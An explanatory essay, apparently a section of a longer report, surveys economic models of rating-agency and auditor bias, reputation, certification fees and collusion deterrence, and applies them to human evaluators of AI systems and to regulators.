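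In 2009, Skreta and Veldkamp argued that shopping inflated credit ratings in the years before the 2008 financial crisis because the assets being rated had become more complex. Issuers had already been paying for ratings for decades, and for most of that time upgrades were more common than downgrades, so the payment arrangement alone could not explain why the bias appeared when it did. Honest agencies give almost the same rating to a simple bond, so the issuer has little to gain by shopping. When they rate a complicated bundle of mortgages, they disagree more, and the issuer can choose the rating it prefers.

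In the chimney example, if a better instrument cut the standard deviation to a fifth, the true emissions would be 2.5 standard deviations over the limit, and the chance of at least one pass in three readings would be less than 2%. Shopping therefore helps the audited party most where measurement is poor, which is also where relying parties are least able to check the result themselves.

### The credit ratings game

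Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro (2010), in *The Credit Ratings Game*, combine shopping with rating agencies that may lie. An issuer wants to sell an investment that is equally likely to be good or bad. A good one never defaults and a bad one sometimes does. The game with one agency runs as follows:

1. The agency posts its fee.
2. It studies the investment and receives a signal, which is usually right. It then shows the issuer a report of "good" or "bad", which need not match the signal.
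3. The issuer decides whether to buy and publish the report, and sets a price for the investment.
4. Investors decide how much to buy.
5. The investment pays out or defaults. If it defaults after the agency turned a bad signal into a good report, investors find out and ignore the agency from then on.

The posted fee is the same for either report, but the issuer has no reason to buy a bad one, so the agency earns the fee only by reporting "good". The SEC described this as typical of the industry.

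Sophisticated investors understand the agency's incentives, while trusting investors take every rating at face value. Bolton and colleagues suggest that the trusting investors might be pension fund managers, whose pay depends little on how their investments perform.

Suppose ten investors would together pay 420 for an unrated investment, and each trusting investor would spend 60 on one with a good rating. If eight are trusting, the issuer can collect 480 from them alone, so a good rating is worth up to 60 to the issuer even if the two sophisticated investors disregard it. If nine are trusting, the rating is worth 120. Suppose also that an investment with a bad signal has a 40% chance of default, and that an agency caught lying would lose 200 in future profits. The expected cost of a lie is then 80. With nine trusting investors, the agency charges 120 and gives every investment a good rating.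 With eight, it tells the truth. It then charges at most 80, because at a higher fee the sophisticated investors would know that lying was profitable.

Bolton and colleagues therefore expect inflated ratings in booms, when more investors are trusting and defaults are rarer. They assume that investors can always tell after a default whether the agency lied, which they admit is somewhat extreme. Real agencies can claim they made an honest mistake, so the expected penalty for lying is probably lower than in the model.

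### Why a second agency can make things worse

A second agency brings more information, but it also gives the issuer another chance of a good report. Suppose two agencies are truthful and each is independently right 90% of the time. The chance that a bad investment gets at least one approval is 10% with one agency and 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19% with both. The issuer buys and publishes only the good report, then raises the price of the investment. Trusting investors overpay, while sophisticated investors may stay out of the market. Bolton and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, two truthful agencies produce a lower total gain than one.

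Competition does help if it makes lying agencies truthful, because two truthful agencies do better than one that lies. A second good rating adds less to the sale price than the first, so each competitor earns less from inflating its ratings than a monopolist would. However, competition also lowers the future profits that an agency risks by lying. When Bolton and colleagues extend the game to two periods and calculate those profits within the model, the two effects cancel out. Competing agencies then lie under the same conditions as a monopolist, and monopoly always does better than competition.

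In 2008 New York's attorney general, Andrew Cuomo, made the fee truly flat through an agreement with the three main rating agencies. Under it, issuers pay for the initial review in advance, whatever it finds. In the model, this stops agencies from inflating ratings, because a good report no longer earns them more, but issuers can still shop around for the best rating. If agencies must also publish every rating that an issuer has paid for, the market does as well as the agencies' information allows. Even then, issuers could sound out agencies informally before ordering a rating.

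If accuracy is expensive and nobody can observe its effort, an agency paid in advance also does best by collecting the fee and doing no real analysis. Issuers would foresee this and stop hiring the agency, so Bolton and colleagues want regulators to oversee rating methods as well.

The main analysis covers a single investment, which makes the advance fee look more effective than it would be with regular customers. In a sample of subprime mortgage securities that the SEC examined, 12 arrangers accounted for 80% of the business. An agency that loses one of these arrangers loses its future fees, however those fees are paid. Bolton and colleagues themselves find that an agency is more prone to inflate ratings for issuers that return often or sell large amounts.

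### Certificates that reveal very little

A certifier that cannot lie may still tell relying parties almost nothing. Lizzeri's *Information revelation and certification intermediaries* (1999) studies a certifier that commits in advance to a disclosure rule, such as publishing the exact quality, a grade, or only the fact that a test took place. Lizzeri shows that in a range of settings, a monopoly certifier does best by revealing only whether quality is above some minimal standard, and can still capture a large share of the gains from trade.

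Suppose sellers know the quality of their goods, which is spread evenly between 0 and 100, and buyers pay whatever they expect the quality to be. The certifier charges 50 for a certificate marked only "tested". Buyers assume that anything without a certificate is worthless, so a seller without one gets 0. A seller with one gets 50, the average quality, and pays all of it to the certifier. Nearly every seller buys the certificate, and buyers learn nothing from it.

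If the same certifier published exact results for a flat fee, sellers of poor goods would refuse to pay. Its best fee would be 25, which only sellers with a quality above 50 would pay, so it would earn an average of 12.5 across all sellers instead of 50. A vague certificate is more profitable because it is worth the same to every seller, so the certifier can charge them all its full value with a single price.

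*The irrelevance of fee structures for certification* (Pollrich and Strausz, 2023) shows that requiring flat fees can make a market less transparent. If the certifier could charge each seller according to that seller's result, it would publish everything and still earn 50 on average. Under a flat fee, it can earn the same only by grouping good and bad sellers together. The model leaves out lying, which reformers wanted flat fees to prevent. The loss of transparency is also harmless in the model, because every good still finds a buyer. But that loss would matter to families near a factory, who want to know what is in the air.

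One advantage of vagueness is that a seller has no reason to bribe the certifier for a better certificate if all certificates are identical, as *Opacity and honest certification* (2013) notes. But sellers who must work to achieve high quality will only do so when certificates reveal it.

Later models change what sellers know at the start. In *Informative Certification* (Celik and Strausz, 2026), sellers have only a rough idea of their own quality. The monopoly certifier reveals everything they already know, which it can do by offering the same uninformative test at many prices and letting buyers see which price each seller chose. But it holds back new test data, because better sellers expect to do well on an informative test. They would be tempted by the cheap version meant for weaker sellers, and the certifier would have to lower its prices to keep them from taking it. In one of the paper's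 examples, the certifier produces no new data.

*Certification Design with Common Values* (Asseyer and Weksler, 2024) models sellers who know nothing about their quality before testing. The certifier offers a precise test at such a high fee that only some sellers take it, and those with bad results pass as untested. A cruder test can inform the market better if it is cheap enough for everyone to buy. They cite the American Energy Star label, which has only a few grades but covers 96% of the dishwasher market. By contrast, only about half of municipal bonds carry a credit rating.

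Competition works very differently here than in the credit ratings game. Lizzeri found that it can lead certifiers to reveal everything. If one certifier sells the vague certificate, a rival can offer exact results to sellers of above-average goods. As those sellers leave, the average quality behind the vague certificate falls, so the best remaining sellers want to leave too. This result assumes that buyers read each certificate correctly and certifiers stick to their announced rules. Bolton and colleagues instead model trusting investors and agencies that make no such commitment. The effect of more competition on evaluation therefore depends largely on who reads the findings and who controls their publication.

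### Drift without intent

In all these models, evaluators and audited parties know what they are doing. The "moral seduction" that Moore and colleagues describe can happen without their noticing, because the pressures build up gradually. For example, an auditor might accept a client's optimistic estimate of unpaid bills because the rules allow a range. The next year, the auditor starts from that estimate, so a slightly more optimistic one seems reasonable. The cumulative result may be badly wrong even though the auditor can sincerely defend each decision.

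This kind of bias is hard to identify in a real case. MIT Sloan Management Review's *The Impossibility of Auditor Independence* opens with Phar-Mor, a discount drugstore chain that went bankrupt in 1992. Its former auditor, Coopers & Lybrand, had failed to detect $985 million in overstated earnings, and a jury found the firm liable to investors for fraud. But an auditor who deliberately ignored inflated inventories would have signed the same report as one who believed the client.

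Experiments can control for more. The Smith School of Business describes one in which highly experienced auditors reviewed a client that was in merger talks. In some cases, the client's managers only asked the auditors to keep the merger in mind. In others, the managers asked the auditors to waive further corrections and made their future engagement depend on the merger's success. Pressure from the client reduced the auditors' scrutiny of aggressive accounting, and so did pressure from their own firm. The auditors may have relaxed their scrutiny deliberately, so this is weaker evidence of unconscious bias than the earlier experiment with an imaginary client.

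The bias in that experiment arose with no fee or renewal at stake, so a flat fee or guaranteed renewal would probably do little about drift. Moore and colleagues also criticise reforms that improve the appearance of independence more than independence itself. The 2002 law, for instance, requires an audit's lead partner to rotate every five years, but the client can keep the same firm, and the new partner inherits the same relationship.

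In a 2006 exchange, the accounting scholar Nelson argued for trusting the profession and collecting more data before making deeper reforms. In *Reports of solving the conflicts of interest in auditing are highly exaggerated*, Bazerman, Moore and colleagues (2006) replied that doing nothing was the greater risk, and that the auditing industry had used such arguments to defend a system that benefits it.

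### Matching remedies to causes

The table sets out what each remedy would probably do. Several entries are inferences from the models and experiments rather than measured effects.

| Remedy | Reward through renewal | Shopping | Vague certificates | Unconscious drift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat fee, paid in advance | Remains | Remains | May get vaguer | Remains |
| Single fixed term with no renewal | Ends, unless the client buys other services | Remains | Remain | Has less time to build up |
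| Publication of every result ordered | Remains | Ends, apart from informal soundings | Remain | Remains |
| More evaluators competing for clients | May grow, since a strict one is easier to replace | Grows | May become informative | Remains |
| Evaluator assigned by an outsider | Ends, if clients cannot influence later assignments | Ends, if clients cannot order extra tests | Remain, unless the outsider also decides what to publish | Probably weakens |

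Having an outsider assign evaluators reduces the value of leniency the most, but the conditions in its row are easy to break. For example, the administrator of a pooled fund might ask companies each year how satisfied they were with their evaluators, and use the answers to assign the next round of work. If a critical report still lowers an evaluator's chance of getting an assignment worth 20 from 0.9 to 0.5, leniency is worth 8 again.

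## When does an evaluator's reputation keep it honest?

An evaluator that goes easy on one client may lose the trust of everyone else who reads its reports. When critics accused credit rating agencies of deliberate laxity before the 2008 crisis, the agencies replied that laxity would have been too dangerous because their reputation was at stake.

The argument has some force because clients also need the evaluator to have a good reputation. A factory buys a laboratory's certificate partly to convince its bank. If the bank does not believe the laboratory, the certificate is worth nothing to the factory, and the laboratory cannot sell it. In 2002, Sony Pictures was fined $325,000 for inventing reviews of its own films and attributing them to a real newspaper. Sony could have praised the films under its own name, but few people would have believed it. Cole and Cooley's *Rating Agencies* presents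 a model in which concern for reputation keeps ratings sound even though issuers pay for them.

### The honesty condition

Whether reputation works depends on how much an evaluator gains from a false report and how much it risks. It has no financial reason to publish one if

gain from the false report ≤ chance of exposure × future profit lost.

A dishonest evaluator can gain a bribe, a better chance of renewal or the money it saves by skipping work. In early 2002 the German government recalled the meat of 26,000 cattle because a laboratory had carried out 40,000 unreliable tests for mad cow disease, mainly to save money.

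Suppose a laboratory makes a profit of 2 a year and could gain 5 from one false report. Its discount factor is 0.9, meaning that it values a profit of 1 next year at 0.9 today, a profit of 1 the year after at 0.81, and so on. If exposure ends its business from next year, it loses

2 × (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + …) = 2 × 0.9 / (1 − 0.9) = 18.

The chance of exposure must therefore be at least 5/18, or about 28%. If the business doesn't end until the start of year five, the evaluator keeps the first four years' profits and the loss falls to about 11.8.

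| First year of lost business | Loss, valued today | Chance of exposure needed |
|---|---|---|
| Year 1 (next year) | 18 | 28% |
| Year 5 | 11.8 | 42% |
| Year 10 | 7.0 | 72% |
| Year 14 | 4.6 | Even certain exposure is not enough |

The condition also gets harder to meet after the first false report. If the laboratory's past false reports already give it a 50% chance of being ruined next year, it has only half as much to lose from another, so the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest doubles to 56%.

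### Why honest certification needs a high enough fee

An evaluator with thin profit margins has little future profit to protect. In *Honest certification and the threat of capture*, Strausz (2005) worked out how high the fee must be to keep a certifier honest. In his model, a new seller arrives each period with one good whose quality only the seller knows. The certifier posts a fee for an honest test, but it can also offer to certify the good as top quality in return for a bribe. Buyers learn the true quality when they use the good, and they never again trust a certifier that has lied. The certifier therefore stays honest if its future profit is worth more than the bribe.

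For example, suppose goods are worth between 0 and 100 to buyers, with every value equally likely, and testing costs nothing. At a fee of 25, sellers whose goods are worth more than 50 buy the test. The others sell uncertified for 25, the average value of their goods. With a false top certificate, one of these sellers could charge 100, so it would pay a bribe of up to 75. Bribes are often indirect, such as a lucrative contract for other work, so suppose this one is worth only half as much to the certifier, or 37.5. Honest testing earns the certifier an average of 12.5 per period. With a discount factor of 0.9, those future earnings are worth 112.5, more than the bribe, so the certifier refuses it.

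| Fee | Loss from exposure, sole certifier | Loss from exposure, one of two equal certifiers | Value of the best bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 40.5 | 20.3 | 47.5 |
| 10 | 72 | 36 | 45 |
| 15 | 94.5 | 47.3 | 42.5 |
| 25 | 112.5 | 56.3 | 37.5 |

A sole certifier needs a fee of about 6 to stay honest, while two certifiers that share the market equally need about 13. Sharing the market halves what each has to lose but does not reduce the bribe. Strausz concludes that price competition ends with a single certifier, which charges the lowest fee at which it can stay honest. In the example, competition would lower the fee from 25, a monopolist's most profitable fee, to 6. No certifier could win customers by charging less, because buyers would expect it to take bribes.

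Strausz also finds that honesty sometimes requires a fee above the monopoly level. A slightly higher fee barely changes the certifier's profit, but it raises the price of uncertified goods, so their sellers have less to gain from a bribe. The effect is small, and in the example it matters only for discount factors between about 0.745 and 0.75. Below that range, no fee keeps the certifier honest.

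The model also explains why sellers use an outside certifier instead of building their own reputations. A certifier can take a bribe from only one seller at a time, but doing so risks its business with all of them. A seller that brings a good to market once every ten periods would need a discount factor of at least 0.96 to be trusted on its own word, compared with 0.745 for the certifier in the example. DeAngelo uses the same reasoning to argue that an auditor's other clients discourage leniency.

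It would be risky to conclude that regulators should favour a single evaluator. Celik and Strausz showed that a monopolist may hold back test data. The model also assumes that every false certificate comes to light. If only half did, a sole certifier would need a fee of 13, the same as if it had lost half the market to a rival. Strausz notes that real certification markets tend to be concentrated, as his model predicts, but there can be other reasons for this. In 1975, for example, the SEC gave official status to the ratings of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch, which put start-ups at a disadvantage.

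The argument for a high enough fee also applies when there is more than one evaluator. A price cap, or a rule that gives work to the lowest bidder, could save clients money but leave evaluators with too little future income at stake for reputation to keep them honest.

Vague certificates leave sellers less to gain from a bribe, so they can partly make up for a certifier's weak concern for its reputation. *Informational opacity and honest certification* (Pollrich and Wagner, 2013) finds that a certifier that cares enough about the future does not need to be vague.

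### Building a reputation and then spending it

In Strausz's model, buyers trust a certifier fully until they catch it lying. Real evaluators usually have to earn trust, and once they have it they can exploit it. *Rating the raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) models this with a monopoly rating agency that may alternate between honesty and lying as its reputation changes.

In a simplified example with invented numbers, an agency rates one investment a year. Half of the investments are bad, the agency is paid only if it gives a good rating, and a false rating has a 20% chance of being exposed. A trusted agency charges 10, so an honest one earns an average of 5 a year, and its future earnings are worth 45. A false rating brings in 10 and carries an expected loss of 20% × 45 = 9, so the agency inflates the rating.

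A new agency, whose ratings sell for only 2, is better off being honest. If it can earn investors' trust by turning down a bad investment this year, it can expect the same future earnings. A false rating would then bring in 2 and put at least 9 at risk.

Income from other business can keep the trusted agency honest too. Suppose it also earns 1 a year from rating simple corporate bonds, and would lose that income if investors caught it inflating the rating of a complex product. Its future income is then worth 54, so it expects to lose 10.8 by giving a false rating, more than the fee of 10.

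Mathis and colleagues find that reputation keeps the agency honest only if a large enough share of its income comes from sources other than complex products. If complex products are a major source of income, there is always some chance that the agency is too lax, and it is certain to inflate ratings once its reputation is good enough. A long clean record may therefore mean that an evaluator is careful, or that its reputation is now good enough to exploit.

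They also found that, other things equal, the three main agencies gave the top rating to a growing share of subprime mortgage securities over the eight years before the paper. This fits the model, but it also fits Skreta and Veldkamp's explanation that issuers shop among agencies for the best rating.

An evaluator's other business helps keep it honest only if that business depends on its public reputation. Strausz suggests that the 2002 American limits on auditors' consulting may have made capture more likely, because auditors now have less future profit to lose. But an auditor that consults for the company it audits also risks losing that work if it is strict. Consulting for other companies, which the law did not ban, gives an auditor more to lose if its dishonesty is exposed, without giving the audited company more power over it.

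### Booms and slumps

How much an evaluator cares about its reputation also varies with the state of the economy. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro (2013), in *Ratings quality over the business cycle*, found that a rating agency is more likely to issue inaccurate ratings when its fee income is high, skilled analysts are hard to hire and defaults are rare, all of which tend to happen in a boom.

Their agency chooses how much to spend on analysts, not whether to lie or take bribes, and worse analysts mistake more bad investments for good ones. The agency collects its fee only for good ratings, and investors abandon it if an investment it rated good defaults. In a boom, a mistaken good rating brings in more money and is less likely to end in a default. Good analysts also cost more because banks compete for them. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro cite press reports that investment banks offered rating analysts million-dollar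 pay packages at the height of the mortgage boom, and an October 2006 internal email in which a Standard & Poor's employee complained of severe understaffing.

The same effect appears in the honesty condition. If a boom raises the laboratory's gain from a false report from 5 to 8 and leaves its later profits unchanged, the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest rises from 28% to 44%, just when failures are becoming rarer.

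A permanent rise in fees has a less certain effect, because it raises both the gain from a mistaken good rating today and the profits the agency could lose later. High fees therefore do most to keep an evaluator honest when it expects them to last. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro find that an agency spends more on accuracy, in both booms and slumps, if booms last longer. If it expects a slump soon, it has more reason to risk its reputation for profit now.

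Adding a second agency doesn't change the pattern much. Each agency now has an extra reason to be accurate, because it will have the market to itself if its rival loses investors' trust. But this reward shrinks as the rival becomes more careful, so when one agency spends more on accuracy, the other spends less.

### Failures that come late or leave no trace

Reputation is a weaker deterrent when failures appear late or can't be traced to the evaluator. A bond usually either pays or defaults within a few years, but dust from a factory chimney may cause illness decades later, and nobody may be able to connect the illness to a certificate. In the honesty condition, delay reduces the present value of the profits the evaluator would lose, and an untraceable failure brings the chance of exposure close to zero. Employees who expect to leave before a failure comes to light have even less to lose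 than their firm.

One way to deal with late failures is to delay part of the payment. *Who Should Pay for Credit Ratings and How?* (Kashyap and Kovrijnykh, 2013) studies fees that depend on how the rated investment later performs, which can reward accuracy much as a good reputation would. Suppose the laboratory that would lose its business from year five also has 10 in fees held back until that year, and forfeits the money if someone exposes a false report by then. The money is worth 5.9 to it today, so its total loss from exposure rises from 11.8 to 17.7, and the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest falls from 42% to 28%. However, 10 is five times the laboratory's yearly profit, and a small laboratory might not be able to wait for it.

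Delayed payment does not help if nobody traces the failure. A regulator can instead order back-checks, in which someone else repeats the measurement soon after the original report. If back-checks cover a random 30% of reports and reliably catch the false ones, a false report has a 30% chance of exposure, which is just enough to deter the laboratory if exposure ends its business from next year. Publishing an evaluator's full record also helps, since a pattern of errors is easier to recognise than a single error. Bar-Isaac and Shapiro point to SEC rules on disclosing past ratings, and to the Dodd-Frank Act, a 2010 American financial reform that made agencies easier to sue over poor ratings.

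Relying parties may also punish honest evaluators if they can't tell a lie from an honest mistake. Strausz notes that with imperfect detection, buyers could sometimes withdraw their trust even though no capture had occurred. An evaluator might then protect its name by avoiding findings that look wrong rather than by being accurate. A column on the economics site VoxEU argues that caring about reputation is not the same as caring about reliable ratings, because an agency has both public and private information. If its private evidence contradicts what everyone believes, it may find it safer to agree with them.

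### Clients with nowhere else to go

An exposed evaluator loses little if its clients cannot replace it. If half of the laboratory's clients would stay after a scandal, its loss falls from 18 to 9, and the chance of exposure needed to keep it honest rises to 56%.

Jeon and Lovo (2013), in *Credit Rating Industry*, put the market shares of Moody's, Standard & Poor's and Fitch at about 40%, 40% and 15%, and note that the major agencies remained very powerful after the financial crisis had damaged their reputations. This is a problem for Strausz's case for concentration, in which a sole certifier has the most to lose only because buyers are willing to stop trusting it and do without certificates.

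Letting in more competitors can take a long time to work. The SEC gave official status to seven more rating agencies between 2003 and 2008, with little effect on the dominance of the three largest. New competitors also may not be stricter. Jeon and Lovo cite evidence that Standard & Poor's applied tougher standards than the incumbent when it began rating insurers, but also evidence that ratings became less informative as Fitch grew.

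### Certificates that only have to satisfy a rule

A bank has a reason to care whether a rating is accurate if it wants to know whether a borrower will repay, but it may care only that the rating exists if it needs that rating to comply with a regulation. American regulators have relied on ratings since the 1930s. In 1936 they required national banks to buy only bonds that at least two rating manuals placed in the safer grades, and in the early 1980s they limited money market funds to highly rated investments.

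In *The Siskel and Ebert of Financial Markets?* (1999), the legal scholar Partnoy argued that rating agencies sell "regulatory licenses". On this view, issuers pay for a rating because it lowers the cost of complying with regulations, even if nobody believes the rating. An agency therefore keeps its customers as long as it has official status.

*Rating Agencies in the Face of Regulation* (Opp, Opp and Harris, 2013) models what happens when regulation favours highly rated securities. In the model, the number of high ratings always rises, while ratings may become either more or less informative. If the regulatory advantage is large enough, the agency stops gathering information and inflates its ratings.

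Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all securities are good and checking one costs the agency 1. A high rating is worth 10 to an issuer if investors believe it, plus R for the regulatory advantage that comes with any high rating. If the agency checks two securities and approves the good one, it earns 10 + R − 2. If it approves both without checking, investors learn nothing, but each issuer still pays R, so the agency earns 2R. Approving everything is more profitable when R is above 8. Investors know that these ratings carry no information and want them anyway, so the agency deceives nobody and has no trust left to lose.

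Cole and Cooley also blame the decline in the value of ratings more on regulators' reliance on them than on payment by issuers. The Dodd-Frank Act told federal agencies to remove references to ratings from their rules. Jeon and Lovo point out that this does not end the demand for particular grades, because private contracts and investment guidelines use them too. A pollution regulator probably could not remove measurements from its rules in the same way, because it needs some measurement of a chimney's emissions before it can enforce a limit.

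Efing (2013) reached a different conclusion. In that model of bank regulation, the benefits were largest if regulators kept capital rules tied to ratings and disciplined the rating agencies. Regulators could threaten to withdraw an agency's official status after a false report, so that it again has future profits to lose. The threat is credible only if regulators can detect false reports and have other evaluators to turn to.

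## Can pay rules make it unprofitable to buy the evaluator?

Where reputation is too weak to keep evaluators honest, a regulator can try to change what they earn for each report, so that buying a favourable one costs the audited party more than it is worth. Designing such rules is part of mechanism design, the branch of game theory that starts with a desired outcome and looks for rules that lead self-interested people to produce it.

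### Tirole's three-level model

*A prisoner's dilemma model of collusion deterrence* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996) credits Jean Tirole with the first model of bribery in a three-level organisation, published in 1986. In that model, a principal owns a business but cannot run it, an agent does the work, and a supervisor reports on the agent to the principal. In AI evaluation, the principal corresponds to a regulator, the agent to a developer and the supervisor to an evaluator.

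Only the agent knows how productive it is. A productive agent can pretend that the job is hard, do less work and collect the same pay. A supervisor with proof of the agent's productivity can end this advantage, so the agent will pay for silence. In outline, the game runs as follows:

1. The principal sets the supervisor's pay, which can depend on the report.
2. The supervisor examines the agent and either obtains proof or finds nothing.
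3. The agent can offer a side contract that rewards the supervisor for reporting "nothing found".
4. The supervisor reports, and both the principal and the agent pay what they promised.

The supervisor can hide evidence but cannot fabricate it. Since an honest supervisor sometimes finds nothing, the principal can't tell from the report alone whether the supervisor took a bribe. The model assumes both sides honor the side contract, even though no court would enforce it.

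According to Tirole's collusion-proofness principle, any outcome the principal can achieve with a contract that leads to side deals is also achievable with one that does not. The principal can predict the side deal, work out what each party would end up with, and write those amounts into the official contract. The evaluator and the audited party then have nothing left to gain from a side deal. A principal looking for the best contract can therefore consider only collusion-proof ones, under which no side deal makes both parties better off.

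Preventing collusion can still be expensive. If the agent would pay the supervisor everything it gains from silence, a principal that relies on rewards alone has to offer the supervisor as much. Kofman and Lawarrée call this a "bounty-hunter" scheme and say it leaves the principal no better off, because the supervisor collects everything the agent loses. Tirole's supervisor also dislikes risk, and pay that depends on findings is risky. According to *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* (2004), the best contract in his model balances deterring side deals against protecting the supervisor from that risk.

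### What a report has to be worth

Suppose an evaluator finds a dangerous flaw in an AI system, and hiding it is worth 8 to the developer. The developer could pay for silence through a sham consulting contract, but disguising the payment uses up half of it. The evaluator would therefore receive at most 4, and will report the flaw if it expects to be at least 4 better off by doing so:

reward for reporting + chance of a back-check × penalty for hiding ≥ share of the bribe kept × value of hiding.

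A reward of 4 satisfies the condition. So does a random back-check with a probability of 0.2, if the penalty for a hidden flaw is at least 20, because 0.2 × 20 = 4. A reward of 2 with a penalty of 10 also works. (When the two sides are exactly equal, the evaluator is indifferent, and the example assumes it is honest.)

The regulator has to pay a reward every time an evaluator reports a flaw, but with a penalty that deters everyone, it pays only for back-checks. If a quarter of systems have flaws, a reward of 4 costs an average of 1 per evaluation. Back-checking a fifth of the clean reports, at 5 per check, costs an average of 0.75 per evaluation.

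But a small testing company may not be able to pay a penalty of 20. The table shows how much the regulator must add when the evaluator can pay less.

| Most the evaluator can pay | Reward needed with 20% back-checks | Back-checks needed with no reward |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 20% |
| 10 | 2 | 40% |
| 5 | 3 | 80% |
| 2 | 3.6 | Even 100% is not enough |

Raising the official fine above what the evaluator owns adds no deterrence, because the evaluator can't pay the excess. Kofman and Lawarrée suggest penalties other than money, from loss of face to prison. Losing future business after exposure is also a penalty, so an evaluator with a good reputation needs a smaller reward to stay honest.

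Punishing the audited party more harshly can make bribery harder to prevent. If the regulator fines the developer 6 for every reported flaw, hiding one is worth 14 to the developer instead of 8. To turn down a bribe, the evaluator must then expect 7 for reporting, or face a penalty of 35. Kofman and Lawarrée (1993), in *Collusion in Hierarchical Agency*, modelled this effect with a company's shareholders, manager and auditor. Raising the manager's punishment raises the bribe the manager may offer, which makes collusion more expensive to prevent. They conclude that maximum deterrence is undesirable even if punishments have no upper limit and auditing is free. But they also find that auditors are useful only if the manager's liability is high.

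The reward or penalty needed depends heavily on the assumption that disguising a bribe uses up half of it. If the evaluator kept the full 8, the reward would have to be 8 or the penalty 40. *Transaction Costs of Collusion and Organizational Design* traces such losses to the parties' attitudes to risk and finds that these losses vary with the amount at stake, so a regulator cannot safely apply one fixed percentage. A developer that rewards leniency by renewing the contract has nothing to disguise. In the earlier laboratory example, the better chance of renewal was worth the full 8 to the laboratory, so a reward of 4 would not have been enough.

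In all these models, the principal also controls the evaluator's pay. When the auditee pays, the developer writes the contract and has no reason to offer a bonus for bad findings. A regulator would have to require the bonus by law or pay it directly, and the developer could still replace the evaluator the next year.

### When it is cheaper to tolerate some collusion

The collusion-proofness principle can fail if some evaluators would refuse a bribe anyway and the principal doesn't know which ones. In *On the optimality of allowing collusion* (Kofman and Lawarrée, 1996), deterring collusion is costly because the principal has to reward honest auditors as well as dishonest ones. Suppose one evaluator in ten is dishonest and each hidden flaw does harm of 30. Without a reward, the expected harm per flaw is 3, which is less than the reward of 4. The reward becomes worth paying if three evaluators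 in ten are dishonest, because the expected harm is then 9.

The parties can also make a deal before there is any evidence to hide. *Two Types of Collusion in a Model of Hierarchical Agency* (Bac and Kucuksenel, 2006) extends Tirole's model to cases where the agent pays the supervisor not to look. In the extended model, the principal can ignore such deals if supervision is likely to produce information cheaply. Thorough tests of advanced AI systems are often expensive, so a deal to skip them is more of a concern.

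A regulator could punish evaluators for every flaw they miss, whatever the reason, but this would also penalize careful evaluators. If a careful evaluator misses a tenth of flaws, the probability of a back-check is 0.2, and the penalty is 20, the evaluator loses an average of 0.1 × 0.2 × 20 = 0.4 per flawed system. It would need a higher fee to stay in business.

### Evidence that an evaluator can invent

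Tirole's supervisor can hide evidence but cannot make it up. Economists call such evidence hard information, and *A Re-examination of Collusion under Hard and Soft Information* gives the results of a scientific experiment as an example. Soft information, which an evaluator can make up, includes beliefs and subjective assessments. An AI evaluation may contain both hard information, such as a recorded attack that anyone can repeat on the same model, and soft information, such as an opinion that the developer's safety team lacks influence.

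If evaluators can invent flaws, rewarding them for reporting flaws encourages false alarms. In the example, an evaluator that examines a system and finds it sound earns nothing by reporting honestly and 4 by inventing a flaw, which costs the developer 8.

The evaluator could also extort money by threatening a false alarm. Suppose disguising a payment uses up only a quarter of it. The evaluator could demand 7 for a clean report and keep 5.25, more than the reward of 4. The developer would rather pay 7 than lose 8. If disguising the payment used up half of it, the evaluator would gain nothing from extortion, because even a payment of 8 would leave it with only 4, which it could still earn by inventing a flaw.

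In their 1996 model of two supervisors, Kofman and Lawarrée avoid the problem by assuming that a supervisor needs the agent's help to falsify evidence. They note that economists did not yet seem to have studied supervisors who frame the people they examine.

Back-checks can deter false alarms just as they can deter hiding flaws. A 20% chance of a penalty of 20 cancels the reward of 4 for a false alarm. A developer has a strong reason to demand a second test after a false alarm, so the real chance of exposure may be much higher, but only if someone can repeat the test. An opinion about a safety team can't be retested. Kessler (2004), in *Optimal Auditing in Hierarchical Relationships*, finds that whether evidence can be forged also affects how often a principal should want audits. In her model, the frequency of audits makes no difference if a dishonest auditor can only hide evidence. If the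 auditor can forge evidence, the principal benefits from more frequent and more accurate audits.

### A second evaluator

The person who carries out a back-check may also take bribes. Kofman and Lawarrée's 1993 model avoids this problem by assuming that external auditors, though expensive, never collude. Internal auditors cost nothing but may collude with the manager. Under the best contract, the external auditor may be sent at random, much like the 20% back-check.

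Their 1996 paper on the prisoner's dilemma assumes that everyone is corruptible. The principal sends two supervisors at the same time. If their reports disagree, the principal rewards the one who told the truth, who has the evidence to prove it, and punishes the other. The agent therefore has to bribe both supervisors.

In the example, a developer with 8 to gain can offer each evaluator 4, and each keeps 2 of that. Suppose the reward for exposing the other evaluator and the penalty are both 3. Each cell shows the first evaluator's gain, then the second's.

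| | Second reports the flaw | Second hides it |
|---|---|---|
| **First reports the flaw** | 0, 0 | 3, −1 |
| **First hides it** | −1, 3 | 2, 2 |

Each evaluator gains more by reporting the flaw, whatever the other does. They would both be better off if they hid it, but neither can trust the other to do so. In equilibrium the principal pays no rewards, and the penalty is far below 20 because a second evaluator is always present.

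The arrangement doubles the cost of supervision, which Kofman and Lawarrée consider the main reason it is rare. They add that the two supervisors must not be able to communicate, and that collusion becomes more likely if the two meet repeatedly. Preventing communication and repeated meetings is easier when the principal can draw on a large pool of supervisors than when only a few firms can do the work.

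Kofman and Lawarrée show that the principal can save money by sending the second supervisor only some of the time and raising the penalty to compensate, if it sometimes tells the second supervisor that it is second and does not tell the agent whether it has done so. The scheme fails if the supervisors always know who came first, or never do. A second supervisor who knows that the first one lied can earn a reward by exposing the lie, and so asks for a larger bribe. The agent has already paid the first supervisor and doesn't know how much the second one knows, so a bribe large enough to be safe is not worth paying. The simple trade-off between more back-checks and higher penalties therefore depends on back-checkers who do not take bribes.

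### Audits that nobody can verify

Iossa and Legros (2004), in *Auditing and Property Rights*, consider a harder case, in which nobody can check how thoroughly the auditor worked or whether its report is true. They solve this by letting the auditor buy what it examined.

For example, a company manages a public forest, which will be worth 100 to its next user if the company looks after it and 20 if it doesn't. The two outcomes are equally likely. A rival can pay 60 for the right to use the forest next, and can first pay 5 to inspect it. If it buys without inspecting, it breaks even on average. If it inspects first and buys only a healthy forest, it gains 40 half the time, for an average profit of 20 − 5 = 15. So the rival inspects, and its decision to buy reveals what it found. The company receives a bonus if the rival buys, so it has a reason to look after the forest.

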